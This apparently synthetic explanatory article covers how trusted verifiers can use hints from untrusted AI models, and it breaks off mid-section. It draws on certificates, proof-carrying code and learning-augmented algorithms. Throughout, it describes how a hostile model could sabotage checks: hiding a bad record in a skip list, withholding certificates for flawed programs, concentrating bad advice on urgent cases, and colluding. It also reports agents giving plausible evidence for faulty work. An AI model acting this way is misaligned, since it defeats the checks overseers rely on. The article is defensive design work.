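# Speeding up trusted checks with untrusted AI models

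## How an untrusted model can help a trusted check

An AI model can speed up a check without deciding its result. The trusted verifier is the program, procedure or person whose verdict people rely on. It has to establish, for example, whether a proof is correct or whether a set of accounts contains a forbidden payment. An untrusted model, which is an AI system whose output may be wrong by accident or by design, gives the verifier information that might shorten this work. Anything the model gives the verifier is called a hint, and it can be a proposed answer, a starting point, an order in which to examine items, or a list of items to skip. The verifier then follows its own procedure and gives the verdict.

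Cook points out in *Automation and Validation* (2025) that an AI that gets 90% of its work right could be very valuable, provided that someone can pick out the other 10%. Whether a hint from an untrusted model can safely help with that depends on how the verifier uses it.

### Why checking can cost less than solving

In 1903 the American mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that 2^67 − 1, a 21-digit number, is the product of 193,707,721 and 761,838,257,287. Finding the factors reportedly took him the Sundays of three years. A person can check them by hand in well under an hour with one long multiplication. The checker doesn't need to know anything about Cole's method, competence or honesty, because incorrect factors would not multiply to 2^67 − 1.

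Cole's two factors are a certificate, meaning evidence that comes with an answer and that the verifier can check with less work than finding the answer would take. Not every answer has an obvious certificate. If some assignment of values makes a formula of true-or-false variables true, anyone can plug in the values and check. If no assignment does, there are no values to plug in, so the answer has no obvious certificate. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, Philipp (2026) describes a system in which AI agents write checkers for automated solvers, and notes that security analyses often state their strongest results in this negative form, such as "no attack exists" or "no input violates the policy".

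A negative answer then needs a written proof. Consider the four conditions "x or y", "x or not y", "not x or y" and "not x or not y". If x is false, the first condition requires y to be true and the second requires it to be false. If x is true, the third and fourth conflict in the same way, so no assignment satisfies all four. In the proof format that some of Philipp's checkers read, each step names the earlier conditions it uses, in order, so the checker never has to search. Such proofs can still be enormous, and the largest in Philipp's tests took up 4.6 gigabytes.

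A verifier is sound if it does not accept a false claim, or does so only with a small stated probability. It is complete if it accepts a true claim when it gets honest help. *Zero-Knowledge Model Checking* (2026), which concerns proofs that reveal nothing beyond the truth of the claim, gives the standard definitions, in which completeness assumes an honest prover but soundness must hold even against a malicious one. Soundness alone is not enough, because a verifier that rejects every claim is sound but useless. Philipp deliberately gives up some completeness by letting the checkers reject a correct certificate, which loses an answer but does not let a false one in.

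Coverage is the share of cases, branches or errors that a check reaches. The trusted base is all the software, hardware and definitions that must be right for the verdict to be right, and it tends to be larger than it looks. Philipp found that an altered version of one checker still passed formal verification although it printed "verified" every time it rejected something, because the proof did not extend to the lines that print the verdict. The definitions in a proof can also be wrong. Cook examined collision-avoidance software whose formal proof of correctness assumed that aircraft fly at exactly constant velocity and exactly the same altitude.

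### Three uses of a hint

An untrusted model's answer is easiest to rely on when it comes with a certificate, which is evidence that a trusted verifier can check. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of deciding whether a graph, a set of dots with lines between some of them, can be colored red and green so that every line joins a red dot to a green one. If it can, the coloring is the certificate. If it can't, the certificate is a closed loop with an odd number of lines, because colors must alternate around a loop and an odd loop would end with two dots of the same color joined. The verifier only has to check that the loop is in the graph and has an odd number of lines, and doesn't need the theorem that every uncolorable graph contains such a loop.

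Seeding requires less trust in the model than pruning, in which the verifier skips part of the check based on the model's hint. In seeding, the hint only determines where the verifier starts or the order in which it proceeds. The verifier still completes the whole check unless it finds something that determines the result sooner.

The condition on which all this rests is that the rule for accepting must not depend on the hint. The verifier may read the hint, follow it and even use it as evidence, but the designer has to fix what counts as enough evidence before the hint arrives. McConnell and colleagues write the requirement as an implication. Let *x* be the input, *y* the proposed output and *w* the certificate. Let *W*(*x*, *y*, *w*) mean that the certificate passes the checker's test, and *ψ*(*x*, *y*) that *y* really is a correct output for *x*. In the simplest case, where every input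 is legitimate, the requirement is:

for all *x*, *y* and *w*: *W*(*x*, *y*, *w*) → *ψ*(*x*, *y*)

The condition must hold "for all *w*", whether the certificate comes from a careful program, was garbled by a bug, or was written by an adversary to fool the checker. An ordering can meet this condition, but a skip list generally can't, because the checker then accepts if every record outside the list is clean, and the list comes from the model.

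A fixed rule can still be too weak. If the rule for factoring were only that two numbers multiply to the right product, a model could answer with 1 and the number itself. McConnell and colleagues warn of a similar problem in sorting, where a list can be in order but contain the wrong elements. *Program Correctness through Self-Certification*, a survey of the same family of methods, shows how to detect this in time proportional to the length of the list. The sorting program also reports which input position each output element came from. The checker compares each output element with the input element at the reported position, then ticks off that position so that it can't be used twice. This works only if the checker uses its own copy of the input, since a program that can alter the input can make a wrong output match.

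### Ten thousand records

Suppose a checker must decide whether any of 10,000 records breaks a rule, and each record takes one minute. The full check takes 10,000 minutes, a little under seven days without a break. If exactly one record breaks the rule, a model that puts it at the top of the list lets the checker find it in one minute. A hostile model that puts it at the bottom makes the checker spend 10,000 minutes, so the bad ordering does no harm compared with the full check. But a checker working in random order would need about 5,000 minutes on average, so sabotage can double the expected wait.

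Ordering the records saves no work if none of them breaks the rule, because the checker must look at every record before it can call the set clean. Ordering therefore helps little where most sets are clean.

The checker also has to make sure that an ordering includes every record exactly once. If a list of 10,000 entries repeats record 4,017 and omits record 912, a checker that simply follows the list will skip record 912. To prevent this, the checker keeps its own tally, as in sorting, and declares the set clean only when it has ticked off all 10,000 records.

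If the model names 9,000 records that the checker may skip, the check takes 1,000 minutes and saves 90% of the time, whether or not there is a violation to find. But a clean report no longer guarantees a clean set, because a hostile model can put the bad record among the 9,000. Checking a random sample of the skipped records can limit this risk, but it takes extra time. Reports of violations remain reliable whatever the model suggests, because the checker has the offending record in hand.

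Sometimes a certificate lets the checker confirm quickly that a file is clean, which no ordering of the checks can do. Suppose the rule forbids a payment of exactly $4,999 and the file lists payments by increasing amount. A model can then point to two neighboring records, one of $4,998 and one of $5,001, and the checker needs two minutes instead of seven days. This example is adapted from McConnell and colleagues, who also point out that the two records prove nothing unless the file is in order, and that detecting every lapse in the order would in general require reading the whole file. So either the checker must have sorted the file itself, or the sorting becomes part of the trusted base.

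### From program checking to AI safety

Computer scientists worked out most of this for ordinary buggy software. In *Designing Programs that Check Their Work* (1995), Blum and Kannan asked how to check a program's answer on one input without proving the program correct in general. Their checker may also run the program on other inputs. It must accept with high probability if the program is correct on every input, and reject with high probability if the answer being checked is wrong. If that answer is right but the program is wrong on some other input, the checker may accept or reject.

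Multiplying matrices (square tables of numbers) shows how much computation such a checker can save. A program takes two matrices *A* and *B* and returns *S*, supposedly their product. The checker in UC Davis' *Lecture 10* picks a random list of numbers *r* and compares *Sr* with *A*(*Br*). For 1,000 by 1,000 matrices, this takes about three million multiplications, while computing the product by the schoolbook method takes a billion. If *S* is wrong, the two results agree for only a small fraction of the possible choices of *r*, so a random *r* almost never lets the error through. The checker has to draw *r* after the program has returned *S*, because a hostile program that had *r* in advance could construct a wrong *S* that passes the check.

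Blum and Kannan let a checker be arbitrarily complex, so long as it was efficient, and assumed it was correct. McConnell and colleagues wanted checkers that were easier to trust. A certifying algorithm must produce a certificate with each output, and its checker must be so simple that any programmer could get it right. The idea grew out of a bug in LEDA, a library of algorithms, in its test of whether a graph can be drawn on a page without crossing lines. LEDA's program for finding the largest set of lines in a graph that share no endpoints has 280 lines of code, and its checker has 26. The test for crossing lines has 900, and its checker has 130. Certificates can slow a program down, and producing and checking them makes the test for crossing lines between two and ten times slower.

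In *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), Necula considered how a computer could safely run a program from an untrusted source at full speed. The receiver publishes a safety policy, and the supplier attaches a proof that the program obeys it. The receiver itself derives, from the code it received, the formula that must be true if the code is safe, then checks whether the proof establishes that formula. Tampering with the code or the proof usually causes a rejection, and if the altered package still passes, the altered code is also safe. Necula preferred this to a cryptographic signature, which shows only who wrote the code, because trusted people make mistakes and occasionally act maliciously.

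The trusted base was the weak point. In *Foundational Proof Checkers with Small Witnesses* (2003), Wu, Appel and Stump counted about 26,000 lines of trusted code in a later checker of Necula's, and reported that other researchers had found an unsound rule in the system it served. Their own group had reduced the base to 2,668 lines, but its proofs could be 1,000 times as large as the program. They then proposed a design that added 244 trusted lines and made the certificates small again.

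That later checker, described in *Oracle-based checking of untrusted software* (2001), searches for the proof itself. The supplier sends only a stream of bits that tells it which branch to take at each choice. If the bits are wrong, the checker fails to find a proof. Like pruning, this leaves most branches unexplored, but it is safe because the checker accepts only when it has completed a valid proof. An unexplored branch can make it reject a true claim but never accept a false one. Skipping parts of a search is dangerous when the verdict depends on finding nothing, as it does with the records.

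Eric Drexler is the best-known advocate in AI safety of getting useful work from untrusted systems. His *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025) proposes dividing large tasks so that competing models draft plans and criticize them, humans choose among the plans with advice from other models, specialized agents carry out the steps, and further systems monitor the work and report to humans. Drexler had the idea by around 1990, when the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky urged him to publish it.

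Drexler's arrangement is looser than Necula's because no short checker decides whether a plan is good. Its guarantee depends instead on collusion being difficult. A few similar systems that communicate freely can collude easily, but collusion becomes hard when there are many diverse systems with narrow channels between them and a single defector can expose the rest. This argument is plausible, but it rests on incentives and design rather than a theorem. It is strongest where a critic can point to a flaw that a human can confirm directly, because the critic then supplies only a seed.

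*Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) extends proof-carrying code to AI agents that users did not build and may be unable to inspect. Philipp's agents write all the code and proofs, and a solver's answer counts only if a verified checker accepts its certificate.

### Random error, systematic error and sabotage

The value of a guarantee depends on the kind of failure it covers. In the records example, suppose that five of the 10,000 records break the rule and that the model wrongly puts a bad record on the skip list 10% of the time. If these mistakes are random and independent, the model hides all five with probability 0.1^5, or one in 100,000. But if the error is systematic, for example because all five involve a foreign currency that the model misreads, it hides all five together, and running it again produces the same list. A model that is deliberately sabotaging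 the check can sort 9,999 records correctly and misplace the one that matters, so a low error rate in testing offers little protection.

Taking a vote among several models helps with random errors but much less with errors that aren't random. Software engineers learned this from N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program and a vote decides between the results. *N-Version Programming... For the nth Time* (2009) describes the method's assumption that bugs in the different versions are random and uncorrelated. Several copies of one AI model fit that assumption poorly.

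Theorems about hints also differ in whether they cover sabotage. In *Learning-Augmented Algorithms*, Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026) survey algorithms that use fallible predictions, and distinguish advice that is independently correct with some minimum probability from predictions that may be wrong in any way. A performance bound that holds for every possible prediction covers sabotage, but one that needs independent errors does not. *A Multi-Prover Interactive Protocol for Certification of Resolution Refutations* (2026) describes a scheme in which a verifier questions two possibly dishonest provers and catches false claims however they answer, provided that neither prover's answers depend on the verifier's exchange with the other. The paper therefore proposes such protocols for safety (protection against accidental faults) and advises against them where security against deliberate attack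 is needed.

A sound certificate check requires a correct trusted base but no such assumption about the model. Philipp's agents repeatedly produced plausible evidence for faulty work. Philipp could not tell from the data whether they had made honest mistakes or gamed their objectives, but the design treats both the same way.

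## Theorems on cost and delay when hints may be wrong

If a verifier accepts only what it has checked itself, a bad hint can't make its verdict wrong but can still waste time. Researchers on learning-augmented algorithms have proved limits on how much time a bad hint can waste. Most of their theorems concern ordinary computing problems such as scheduling, storage and route-finding, but the same reasoning applies to a trusted check that uses a hint.

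The usual yardstick is the best possible cost, meaning what someone who knew the whole problem in advance would pay. Write OPT(*I*) for this cost on problem *I*, *ŷ* for the hint and *η* for the hint's error, which is zero when the hint is correct. Zhao and colleagues define three guarantees:

- An algorithm has consistency *c* if its cost is at most *c* × OPT(*I*) whenever *η* = 0.
- It has robustness *r* if its cost is at most *r* × OPT(*I*) for every problem *I* and every hint *ŷ*.
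- It has smoothness *f* if its cost is at most *f*(*η*) × OPT(*I*), where *f* never falls as the error grows.

If the algorithm makes random choices, its cost is the average over those choices. A smooth algorithm need not be robust. For instance, if *f*(*η*) = 1 + *η*, a bad enough hint can make the cost arbitrarily large.

### Waiting for a certificate

In the standard example, ski rental, a skier can rent skis for $1 a day or buy them for $100, but doesn't know how long the season will last. Without a forecast, the best fixed rule is to rent for 99 days and buy on the 100th, which never costs more than about twice the least the skier could have spent.

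A skier chooses how far to trust a forecast by setting a parameter λ between 0 and 1, where a smaller λ means more trust. If the forecast is for 100 days or more, the skier buys skis on day 100λ, and otherwise on day 100/λ. Zhao and colleagues give this rule's consistency as 1 + λ and its robustness as 1 + 1/λ. With λ = 1/2, the skier buys on day 50 or day 200, and the bounds are 1.5 and 3.

| Forecast | Actual season | Skier pays | Best possible | Ratio |
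|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 100 days or more | $149 | $100 | 1.49 |
| Long | 50 days | $149 | $50 | 2.98 |
| Short | 60 days | $60 | $60 | 1 |
| Short | 200 days or more | $299 | $100 | 2.99 |

Between these extremes, the bound is 1 + λ + *η*/((1 − λ) × OPT), which rises with the error *η*. If the forecast is 120 days and the season lasts 90, the bound is 2.17, but the skier pays $149 instead of $90, a ratio of 1.66.

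A verifier waiting for a certificate faces the same choice. Suppose each day of waiting costs $1, a full check costs $100, and checking the certificate costs almost nothing. The certificate's arrival corresponds to the end of the season, and the model's own estimate of the arrival date is the forecast. A hostile model can predict that a certificate will arrive within a week and never send one. The verifier then waits 199 days before running the full check and spends $299 in total, about three times the $100 it would have spent by running the check immediately. The model can't raise the cost beyond that, and the verdict is still correct.

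Even that wait is longer than necessary. When the forecast is short, buying on day 100 instead of day 200 costs nothing extra if the forecast is right, and it cuts the worst case from about three times the lowest possible cost to about twice. Li, Christianson and Li (2025), in *Prediction-Specific Design of Learning-Augmented Algorithms*, showed that the standard rule misses such improvements because it meets only one pair of bounds for all forecasts. Their rule gets the best available trade-off for each forecast.

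*Optimal Robustness-Consistency Trade-offs for Learning-Augmented Online Algorithms* (Wei and Zhang, 2020) proves that no rule without random choices can beat the pair of a 1 + λ consistency and a 1 + 1/λ robustness when the purchase price *B* is large. If the forecast is for a very long season, the skier must buy by about day λ*B* to stay within 1 + λ times the best cost when the forecast is right. An adversary can then end the season on the day of the purchase, when the skier has paid about λ*B* + *B* for skiing that would have cost λ*B* to rent. If the skier chooses the day at random, the paper's formula allows a consistency of about 1.22 instead of 1.5 at a robustness of 3, but only on average and only if the adversary can't see the choice in advance.

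### Searching from a guessed position

In some exact searches, a bad hint can do only very little harm. Suppose a trusted program has to find an item in a sorted list of a million items. Binary search compares the item with the middle of the list, discards the half that can't contain it, and repeats. It needs about 20 comparisons, because 2^20 is just over a million.

If a model guesses the item's position, the program can start there and check the entries 1, 2, 4, 8, … places away, moving toward the item, until it passes the item. If the guess is off by *η* places, this takes about log₂ *η* steps. The item then lies in a stretch of at most about *η* places, and a binary search of that stretch takes about log₂ *η* more steps, for a total of about 2 log₂ *η*.

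A guess that is off by 10 places therefore takes about 7 comparisons. One that is off by 1,000 takes about 20, which saves nothing, and the worst possible guess takes about 40. The answer is always right because the program compares the item with the list itself. If the item is missing, the search ends at two adjacent entries that it would have to be between, which proves its absence, as with the payment records.

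The designer can lower the worst case by having the program give up on the guess sooner. If the program makes five jumps and then starts an ordinary binary search, it never needs more than about 26 comparisons, but the guess helps only when it is within 16 places of the correct position.

Some databases use a similar method, called a learned index, in which a model predicts where a record is and the program searches nearby. The designers may have certified that the model is never off by more than, say, 100 places. Zhao and colleagues point out that this certificate depends on the specific model and data, so it doesn't make the method robust to arbitrary error. To find the record whatever the model predicts, the program must be able to widen its search to the whole index.

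### Sharing time with a fallback

Other searches have no sorted list to limit the time lost to a bad hint. A bad suggestion about how to prove a theorem can make a program search forever. The general remedy is to run the trusted procedure without the hint (the fallback) alongside the guided search.

Suppose the fallback gets a share λ of the computing time and the guided search gets the rest. The guided search then takes 1/(1 − λ) times as long as it would alone, and the fallback takes 1/λ times as long. The verifier stops as soon as either has an answer, so:

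time ≤ min(*T*_guided/(1 − λ), *T*_fallback/λ)

Suppose a good hint leads to the answer in 1 hour and the fallback takes 100 hours. With λ = 0.5, the verifier needs 2 hours if the hint is good and at most 200 if it is useless. With λ = 0.9, it needs 10 hours if the hint is good and at most about 111 if it is useless. The guided search and the fallback must apply the same rule for accepting an answer. The guided search also must not be able to take more than its share of the processor or change the fallback's memory.

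If the designer knows that a good hint works within an hour, it is simpler and better for the verifier to run the guided search for one hour and then switch if it hasn't finished. This takes 1 hour with a good hint and 101 hours with a bad one. Sharing time is useful when nobody knows how long the search takes with a good hint.

Choosing one of the two procedures at random at the start doesn't give the same protection. Zhao and colleagues note that if the guided procedure has no worst-case limit, a random mixture that includes it has none either.

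### Warm starts

A hint can also be a rough solution that a trusted algorithm repairs and then improves. Dinitz, Im and colleagues (2021), in *Faster Matchings via Learned Duals*, applied this to the assignment problem, which is to give each worker one job at the lowest total cost. Their model predicts a price for each worker and each job, rather than who gets which job. Together, these prices are called a dual solution.

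Give each worker and each job a price. The prices are valid if, for every worker and job, their two prices add up to no more than the cost of pairing them. A full assignment uses each worker and each job once, so it can't cost less than the sum of a valid set of prices. Suppose Ann charges $3 for job 1 and $5 for job 2, while Bob charges $4 and $9. Prices of $3 for Ann, $4 for Bob, $0 for job 1 and $2 for job 2 are valid and add up to $9. Giving job 2 to Ann and job 1 to Bob costs exactly $9, so no assignment is cheaper.

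Suppose the model predicts 6 for Bob instead of 4. The prices of Bob and job 1 then exceed the cost of pairing them by 2. The repair step starts from any worker or job, finds its pairing with the largest excess, lowers its price by that amount, and moves on to the partner in that pairing. If it starts from Bob, it lowers his price to 4, which makes all the prices valid again. The repair takes time proportional to the number of workers, jobs and possible pairings. Dinitz and colleagues proved that the total difference between the repaired prices and the best ones is at most three times the total difference for the predicted prices.

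The Hungarian method, a standard exact algorithm, then starts from the repaired prices. When costs are whole numbers, each round raises the sum of the prices by at least 1, so the number of rounds can't exceed the remaining error. With *n* workers and jobs and *m* possible pairings, the total time grows at most as *m*√*n* × min(error, √*n*), ignoring logarithmic factors. Even if the prices are useless, the time stays within the Hungarian method's usual bound of about *mn*. But the theorem guarantees a gain only for very good predictions. With 10,000 workers and jobs, the total error in the prices must be well under 100.

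A more recent system, described in *Learning-Augmented Scalable Linear Assignment Problem Optimization via Neural Dual Warm-Starts* (Yavlovich, Agbaria and colleagues, 2026), avoids the repair step. A neural network predicts only the workers' prices, and the program then sets each job's price to the highest value that keeps every pairing valid. The prices are valid and the final assignment is optimal whatever numbers the network produces. Every answer was optimal in tests with up to 16,384 workers. Including the network's running time, the method was more than twice as fast as standard solvers on complex artificial data, 1.25 times as fast on object tracking and 1.5 times as fast on transportation networks.

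Their program also discards predictions that look poor, by counting how many pairings have prices that exactly match their cost. They argue that even if this test misses every bad prediction, the running time approaches that of the ordinary solver on large problems. Their argument holds for the time spent making and testing a prediction, which grows more slowly than the solver's worst-case time, but not for the extra time the solver may take from a bad starting point that passes the test. The solver's time still grows at most as the cube of the problem's size, but one run within that limit can take many times as long as another.

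For some problems, even a perfect answer is useless as a hint. In *Warm-Starting All-Pairs Shortest Paths with Predictions*, Polak and Schmidt (2026) studied how to find the shortest route between every pair of points in a network. The known methods take time roughly proportional to *n*³ for *n* points. Checking a finished table of distances is essentially as hard as computing it, so a verifier given a perfect table would save no time.

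The hint is a certificate that lists promising intermediate stops for each pair. The algorithm computes distances using only those stops, identifies the pairs whose distances the list doesn't prove to be shortest, and recomputes them. Its running time is at most proportional to *n*^2.83 + *ηn*, where *η* counts the pairs with a wrong or unverifiable distance. Since there are *n*² pairs, the worst case is again about *n*³. A badly wrong entry takes no longer to fix than a slightly wrong one, so a saboteur has to corrupt many entries to cause much delay.

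### Choosing which values to check

Hints can also determine which uncertain facts a verifier looks up. In *Learning-Augmented Query Policies*, Erlebach, de Lima and colleagues (2021) considered problems in which the verifier knows a range for each value and can look up the exact number. The aim is to sort the values, find the smallest, or build the network with the lowest total weight, using as few lookups as possible.

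Suppose payment A is between $10 and $30, payment B is between $20 and $40, and the verifier wants to know which is smaller. If the verifier looks up B first and finds $35, it can stop, because A can't be that high. If it finds $25, it must look up A as well. If A is then $15, looking up A alone would have been enough. An adversary can choose values that cause this whichever payment the verifier looks up first, so no fixed rule can guarantee fewer than twice the necessary lookups.

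Erlebach and colleagues used predictions of the exact values to stay within 1.5 times the minimum when the predictions are right, and within twice the minimum however wrong they are. Unlike in ski rental, using predictions doesn't worsen the worst-case guarantee. They also proved that a rule with robustness *β*, for any whole number *β* of at least 2, can't have consistency better than 1 + 1/*β*. Accepting a worst case of three times the minimum could therefore lower the ratio for correct predictions from 1.5 to 1.33 at best.

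The number of wrong predictions is a poor measure of error, because a single one can bring the ratio back to 2. The size of an error can also mislead, since a prediction that is off by $5 may have no effect, while one that is off by $1 may have a large effect if the true value falls inside another payment's range and the predicted value doesn't. Erlebach and colleagues therefore count how many ends of other ranges lie between the predicted and the true value, and their bounds worsen gradually as that count grows.

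These policies leave some values unread without trusting the model, because the known ranges prove that those values can't change the answer. This guarantee would not hold if the ranges came from the model.

### Setting the worst case first

In a safety-critical system, the designer may not be allowed to improve typical performance by making the worst case worse. Agrawal, Baruah and colleagues (2023), in *The Safe and Effective Use of Low-Assurance Predictions in Safety-Critical Systems*, therefore treat robustness as a fixed limit. The designer first decides how much a wrong prediction may worsen performance, then gets as much benefit as possible from correct ones. The paper also sometimes compares performance with that of a sensible procedure that ignores the prediction, since in some problems no algorithm can guarantee performance within a fixed factor of the best possible.

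Their main example is a processor that must finish a job by a deadline while using little energy. The job may need up to 8 units of work, the deadline is at time 10, and power rises with the square of the speed. Without a prediction, the processor runs at speed 0.8 so it can finish even the longest job. A model predicts that the job will need only 5 units, and the designer allows at most 10% extra energy if the prediction is wrong.

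The processor then runs at about 0.66 until time 7.6, by which it will have done 5 units. If the job isn't finished, it speeds up to 1.25 and completes the remaining 3 units by time 10, so it meets the deadline whatever the model predicts. Compared with running without the prediction, the processor uses 17.8% less energy if the prediction is correct or too high, and 10% more if the job needs the full 8 units.

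Agrawal and colleagues also consider a fast AI classifier, which might label an object in a camera image, backed up by a slow trusted one that runs when the fast one answers "I don't know". If the fast classifier takes time *C* and the trusted one takes time *D*, trying the fast one first takes at most 1 + *C*/*D* times the best possible expected time. Skipping it can take *D*/*C* times the best possible expected time. If *C* is 60% of *D*, these ratios are 1.6 and about 1.67, so neither choice can guarantee a ratio of at most 1.5, and a designer given that limit has to report failure.

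This second guarantee covers only time. When the fast classifier is confident, the system uses its label without running the trusted classifier. A hostile model could therefore give a wrong label with high confidence, and the system would accept it. The energy scheduler doesn't have this problem, because its prediction affects only the processor's speed.

### Hostile predictors

A low error rate offers little protection against sabotage, as with the one misplaced record, but a robustness bound holds even under sabotage. Suppose a verifier shares its time equally between a guided search and a fallback, as above, and handles 1,000 checks. If the hints are good in 990 of them and useless in 10, the average time is just under 4 hours. But a strategic model can choose which 10 checks get the useless hints, and if it picks the urgent ones, each can take 200 hours. The robustness bound limits every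 check to 200 hours, so the designer should ask whether the most urgent check can wait that long.

In *Online Algorithms with Unreliable Guidance*, Dallot, Emek and colleagues (2026) object to models in which each prediction has the same independent chance of being bad. Under that assumption, an algorithm can test some early predictions to estimate the predictor's accuracy and decide how much to trust it. This method fails if the accuracy changes later, and a saboteur can exploit it by giving good predictions until the algorithm trusts them.

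In their own model, each piece of advice is bad with probability *β*, and an adversary who knows the whole sequence of requests chooses the bad advice. They require the guarantee to hold over every stretch of the sequence, so that good performance early on can't offset bad performance later. They also give a simple way to add advice to an existing algorithm, which is to follow the advice with probability *τ* at each step and otherwise ignore it.

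One example is a cache, a small fast memory that must discard a page whenever it needs room for a new one. With room for 100 pages and *τ* = 1/2, perfect advice keeps the number of misses within 4 times the minimum. If an adversary chooses all the advice, the limit rises to about 21 times the minimum. This is a weaker guarantee than that of a standard randomized method without advice, which stays within about 10 times the minimum.

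Dallot and colleagues acknowledge that their mathematical model still uses independent coin tosses to decide when advice is bad. If the advice comes from a strategic AI model, only the bound at *β* = 1 is safe to use, because it allows for all advice being hostile. The bound at *β* = 0.01 assumes that the bad 1% of advice falls at random, but such an AI model would save it for the costliest requests.

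### Small errors with large costs

Some algorithms perform well with a perfect hint and badly with one that is almost perfect. Benomar and Perchet (2025), in *On Tradeoffs in Learning-Augmented Algorithms*, call an algorithm brittle if an arbitrarily small error can raise its cost to the worst case.

In the linear search problem, a searcher looks for an object on a straight road without knowing its direction or distance. The searcher walks out in alternate directions, doubling the distance from the start each time, and plans the turns so that one falls at the predicted position. If the object is 1,000 meters away and the prediction is exact, the total walk is about 3,000 meters. If the object is at 1,001 meters, the searcher turns back one meter too soon, walks 2,000 meters past the start in the other direction, and returns. The total is then about 9,000 meters, or nine times the distance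 to the object, which is also the worst-case ratio for the best fixed strategy without a prediction.

The remedy is to aim slightly beyond the predicted position by a random amount. With one setting of Benomar and Perchet's method, the bound for a perfect prediction rises from 3 to 3.2 times the shortest distance, but an error of 0.1% adds only about 0.12 on average. The worst case remains 9. Li and colleagues instead require the good bound to hold for all errors up to a chosen size, which also weakens the bound when the prediction is exact.

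A hostile model can exploit brittleness to cause harm while appearing accurate. A prediction that is off by one meter in a thousand would pass most accuracy tests, yet it triples the searcher's walk. The robustness bound still limits the damage, but once the hint contains any error, it is the only bound that a user of a brittle algorithm can rely on.

### Costs outside the bounds

Most of these theorems leave out the time and computation needed to produce a hint. In the sorted list, a perfect guess saves about 20 comparisons, which take a computer around a microsecond. A call to a large language model takes far longer, so a guess from one can't save time overall. Zhao and colleagues propose adding a penalty for each call to the total that the algorithm tries to minimize. An algorithm that uses hints then can't exactly match the lowest possible total, even if every hint is perfect. Some caching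 algorithms make fewer calls by getting predictions for only a small fraction of requests.

Bounds on separate components also don't combine into a bound on the whole process. Suppose one model-guided component chooses a plan for a proof and another checks it. The first may choose a plan only 10% longer than the shortest, and the second may stay within 3 times the best possible checking time for the plan it receives. But if the slightly longer plan is 50 times harder to check, checking can take 150 times as long as the best possible time for the shortest plan. Zhao and colleagues show that the designer also needs to bound how much each component can increase the minimum work required of the next, because the components' own guarantees don't limit this.

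A shared fallback causes a similar problem. If ten checks share one fallback machine and each fallback run takes 100 hours, a hostile model can trigger all ten runs at once. The last check then finishes after 1,000 hours, even though the theorem is correct for a single check with its own machine.

Language models add a further difficulty because they often output free text. The guarantees require a set of possible hints and a measure of error, which free text lacks unless someone defines them. Zhao and colleagues conclude that free-form output has no guarantee without a new model and proof. Software can convert the text into a number, an ordering or some other defined object, but the proof must then account for failures in the conversion. A model's stated confidence doesn't solve this, since neither the probability it assigns to its words nor agreement among repeated answers shows that an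 answer is correct.

Robustness is the easier guarantee to recover. In the search example, the program can limit how much text it reads, take the first valid position it finds, and use the middle of the list if there is none. Any text then yields a valid starting point, and the limit of about 40 comparisons still applies. But there is still no proof that the hint will usually help. Zhao and colleagues describe a study that tested ChatGPT and Gemini as predictors in a streaming algorithm. The algorithm's theorem assumes a predictor of a certain quality, and the tests didn't prove that either model meets that standard on all inputs.

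### When no fallback can finish

Robustness depends on having a trusted procedure that works without the hint, and many claims have none that finishes in a reasonable time. Cole could factor a 21-digit number by hand, but no known procedure on an ordinary computer can factor a well-chosen 600-digit number in a human lifetime. A model that had the factors could quickly prove they were correct, but if it withheld them, the verifier would have no practical procedure to switch to.

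In the time-sharing formula, *T*_fallback is then effectively infinite, and a hostile model can make *T*_guided infinite too. The designer can still set a deadline, after which the verifier reports "undecided". This keeps the check sound and limits its running time, but whether the verifier reaches an answer then depends on the model.

A model can also use this power selectively. Suppose it can prove which of 100 programs are safe and which have a flaw, and no fallback can settle either question. It could supply certificates for the 60 safe programs and withhold them for the 40 flawed ones. Every certificate would be genuine and every verdict correct. But a user who treated "undecided" as "probably safe" would run 40 flawed programs, so the system needs a rule for undecided cases that doesn't assume the model had no proof.

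## Theorems on what may be skipped

Unlike a bad ordering, a bad list of what to skip can make the verdict wrong. Skipping is safe if the verifier can prove for itself that the skipped part can't change the answer. Without such a proof, the verifier can check a random sample of the skipped part. This gives a weaker guarantee, but it still doesn't depend on the model being honest.

### Ruling out a branch

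Suppose a van can carry 10 kilograms and a verifier has to confirm which load is worth the most.

| Parcel | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 kg | $42 |
| B | 5 kg | $30 |
| C | 4 kg | $20 |
| D | 3 kg | $12 |

A model suggests A and C, which together weigh exactly 10 kilograms and are worth $62. To confirm that no load is better, the verifier could try all 16 combinations. A method called branch and bound avoids most of this work. It splits the possible loads into branches, here the loads with A and the loads without A, and calculates an upper limit on what any load in each branch can be worth. If a branch's limit is no higher than the best value found so far, the verifier can skip that branch.

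The model can suggest how to calculate the limit by naming a price *p* for each kilogram of space. If every parcel pays for the space it takes up, the value of a load is the total payment plus whatever each parcel is worth beyond its own payment. The payments can't exceed *p* times the available space. So for any price that isn't negative:

value of load ≤ *p* × space + sum of max(0, value − *p* × weight) over the available parcels

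For the loads without A, the model suggests a price of $4 per kilogram. The limit on their value is $40 for the space, plus $10 for B, $4 for C and nothing for D, or $54 in total, so the verifier can drop all eight of them. With A on board, 4 kilograms remain and B no longer fits. At a price of $5 per kilogram, neither C nor D is worth more than the space it takes up, so the limit is $42 for A plus $20 for the space, or $62. These two short sums are enough for the verifier to confirm that no load beats the one the model suggested.

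Suppose a hostile model outputs the load B and C, worth $50, along with a price of $1 and a false claim that no load with A is worth more than $48. The verifier ignores the claimed limit and calculates its own from that price, getting 42 + 4 + 16 + 9 = $71. Since this is more than $50, it keeps the branch, searches it and finds A and C. No other valid price would have caused the verifier to skip the branch, because the branch contains a load worth $62 and the limit can't be lower than that.

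The verifier must also reject any negative prices the model supplies, because the formula fails for those. For example, if 4 kilograms remain and only D is available, a price of −$10 gives a limit of $2, although D is worth $12. The verifier must itself compute the weight and value of the load the model suggests, because an unchecked claim of a load worth $90 would make it drop both branches.

With these precautions, a bad hint can only make the verifier search more branches. But the method needs a limit that is quick to calculate and low enough to rule something out. The 10,000 records have no such limit, because reading one record reveals nothing about the next unless the file is sorted.

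### Filters that never miss a listed item

Suppose the rule forbids payments to any of a million accounts listed on a slow disk. A Bloom filter is a compact summary of such a list that lets a checker skip most disk lookups. It starts as a row of bits, all set to 0. For each listed account, a program uses several hash functions to turn the account number into positions in the row, then sets the bits at those positions to 1.

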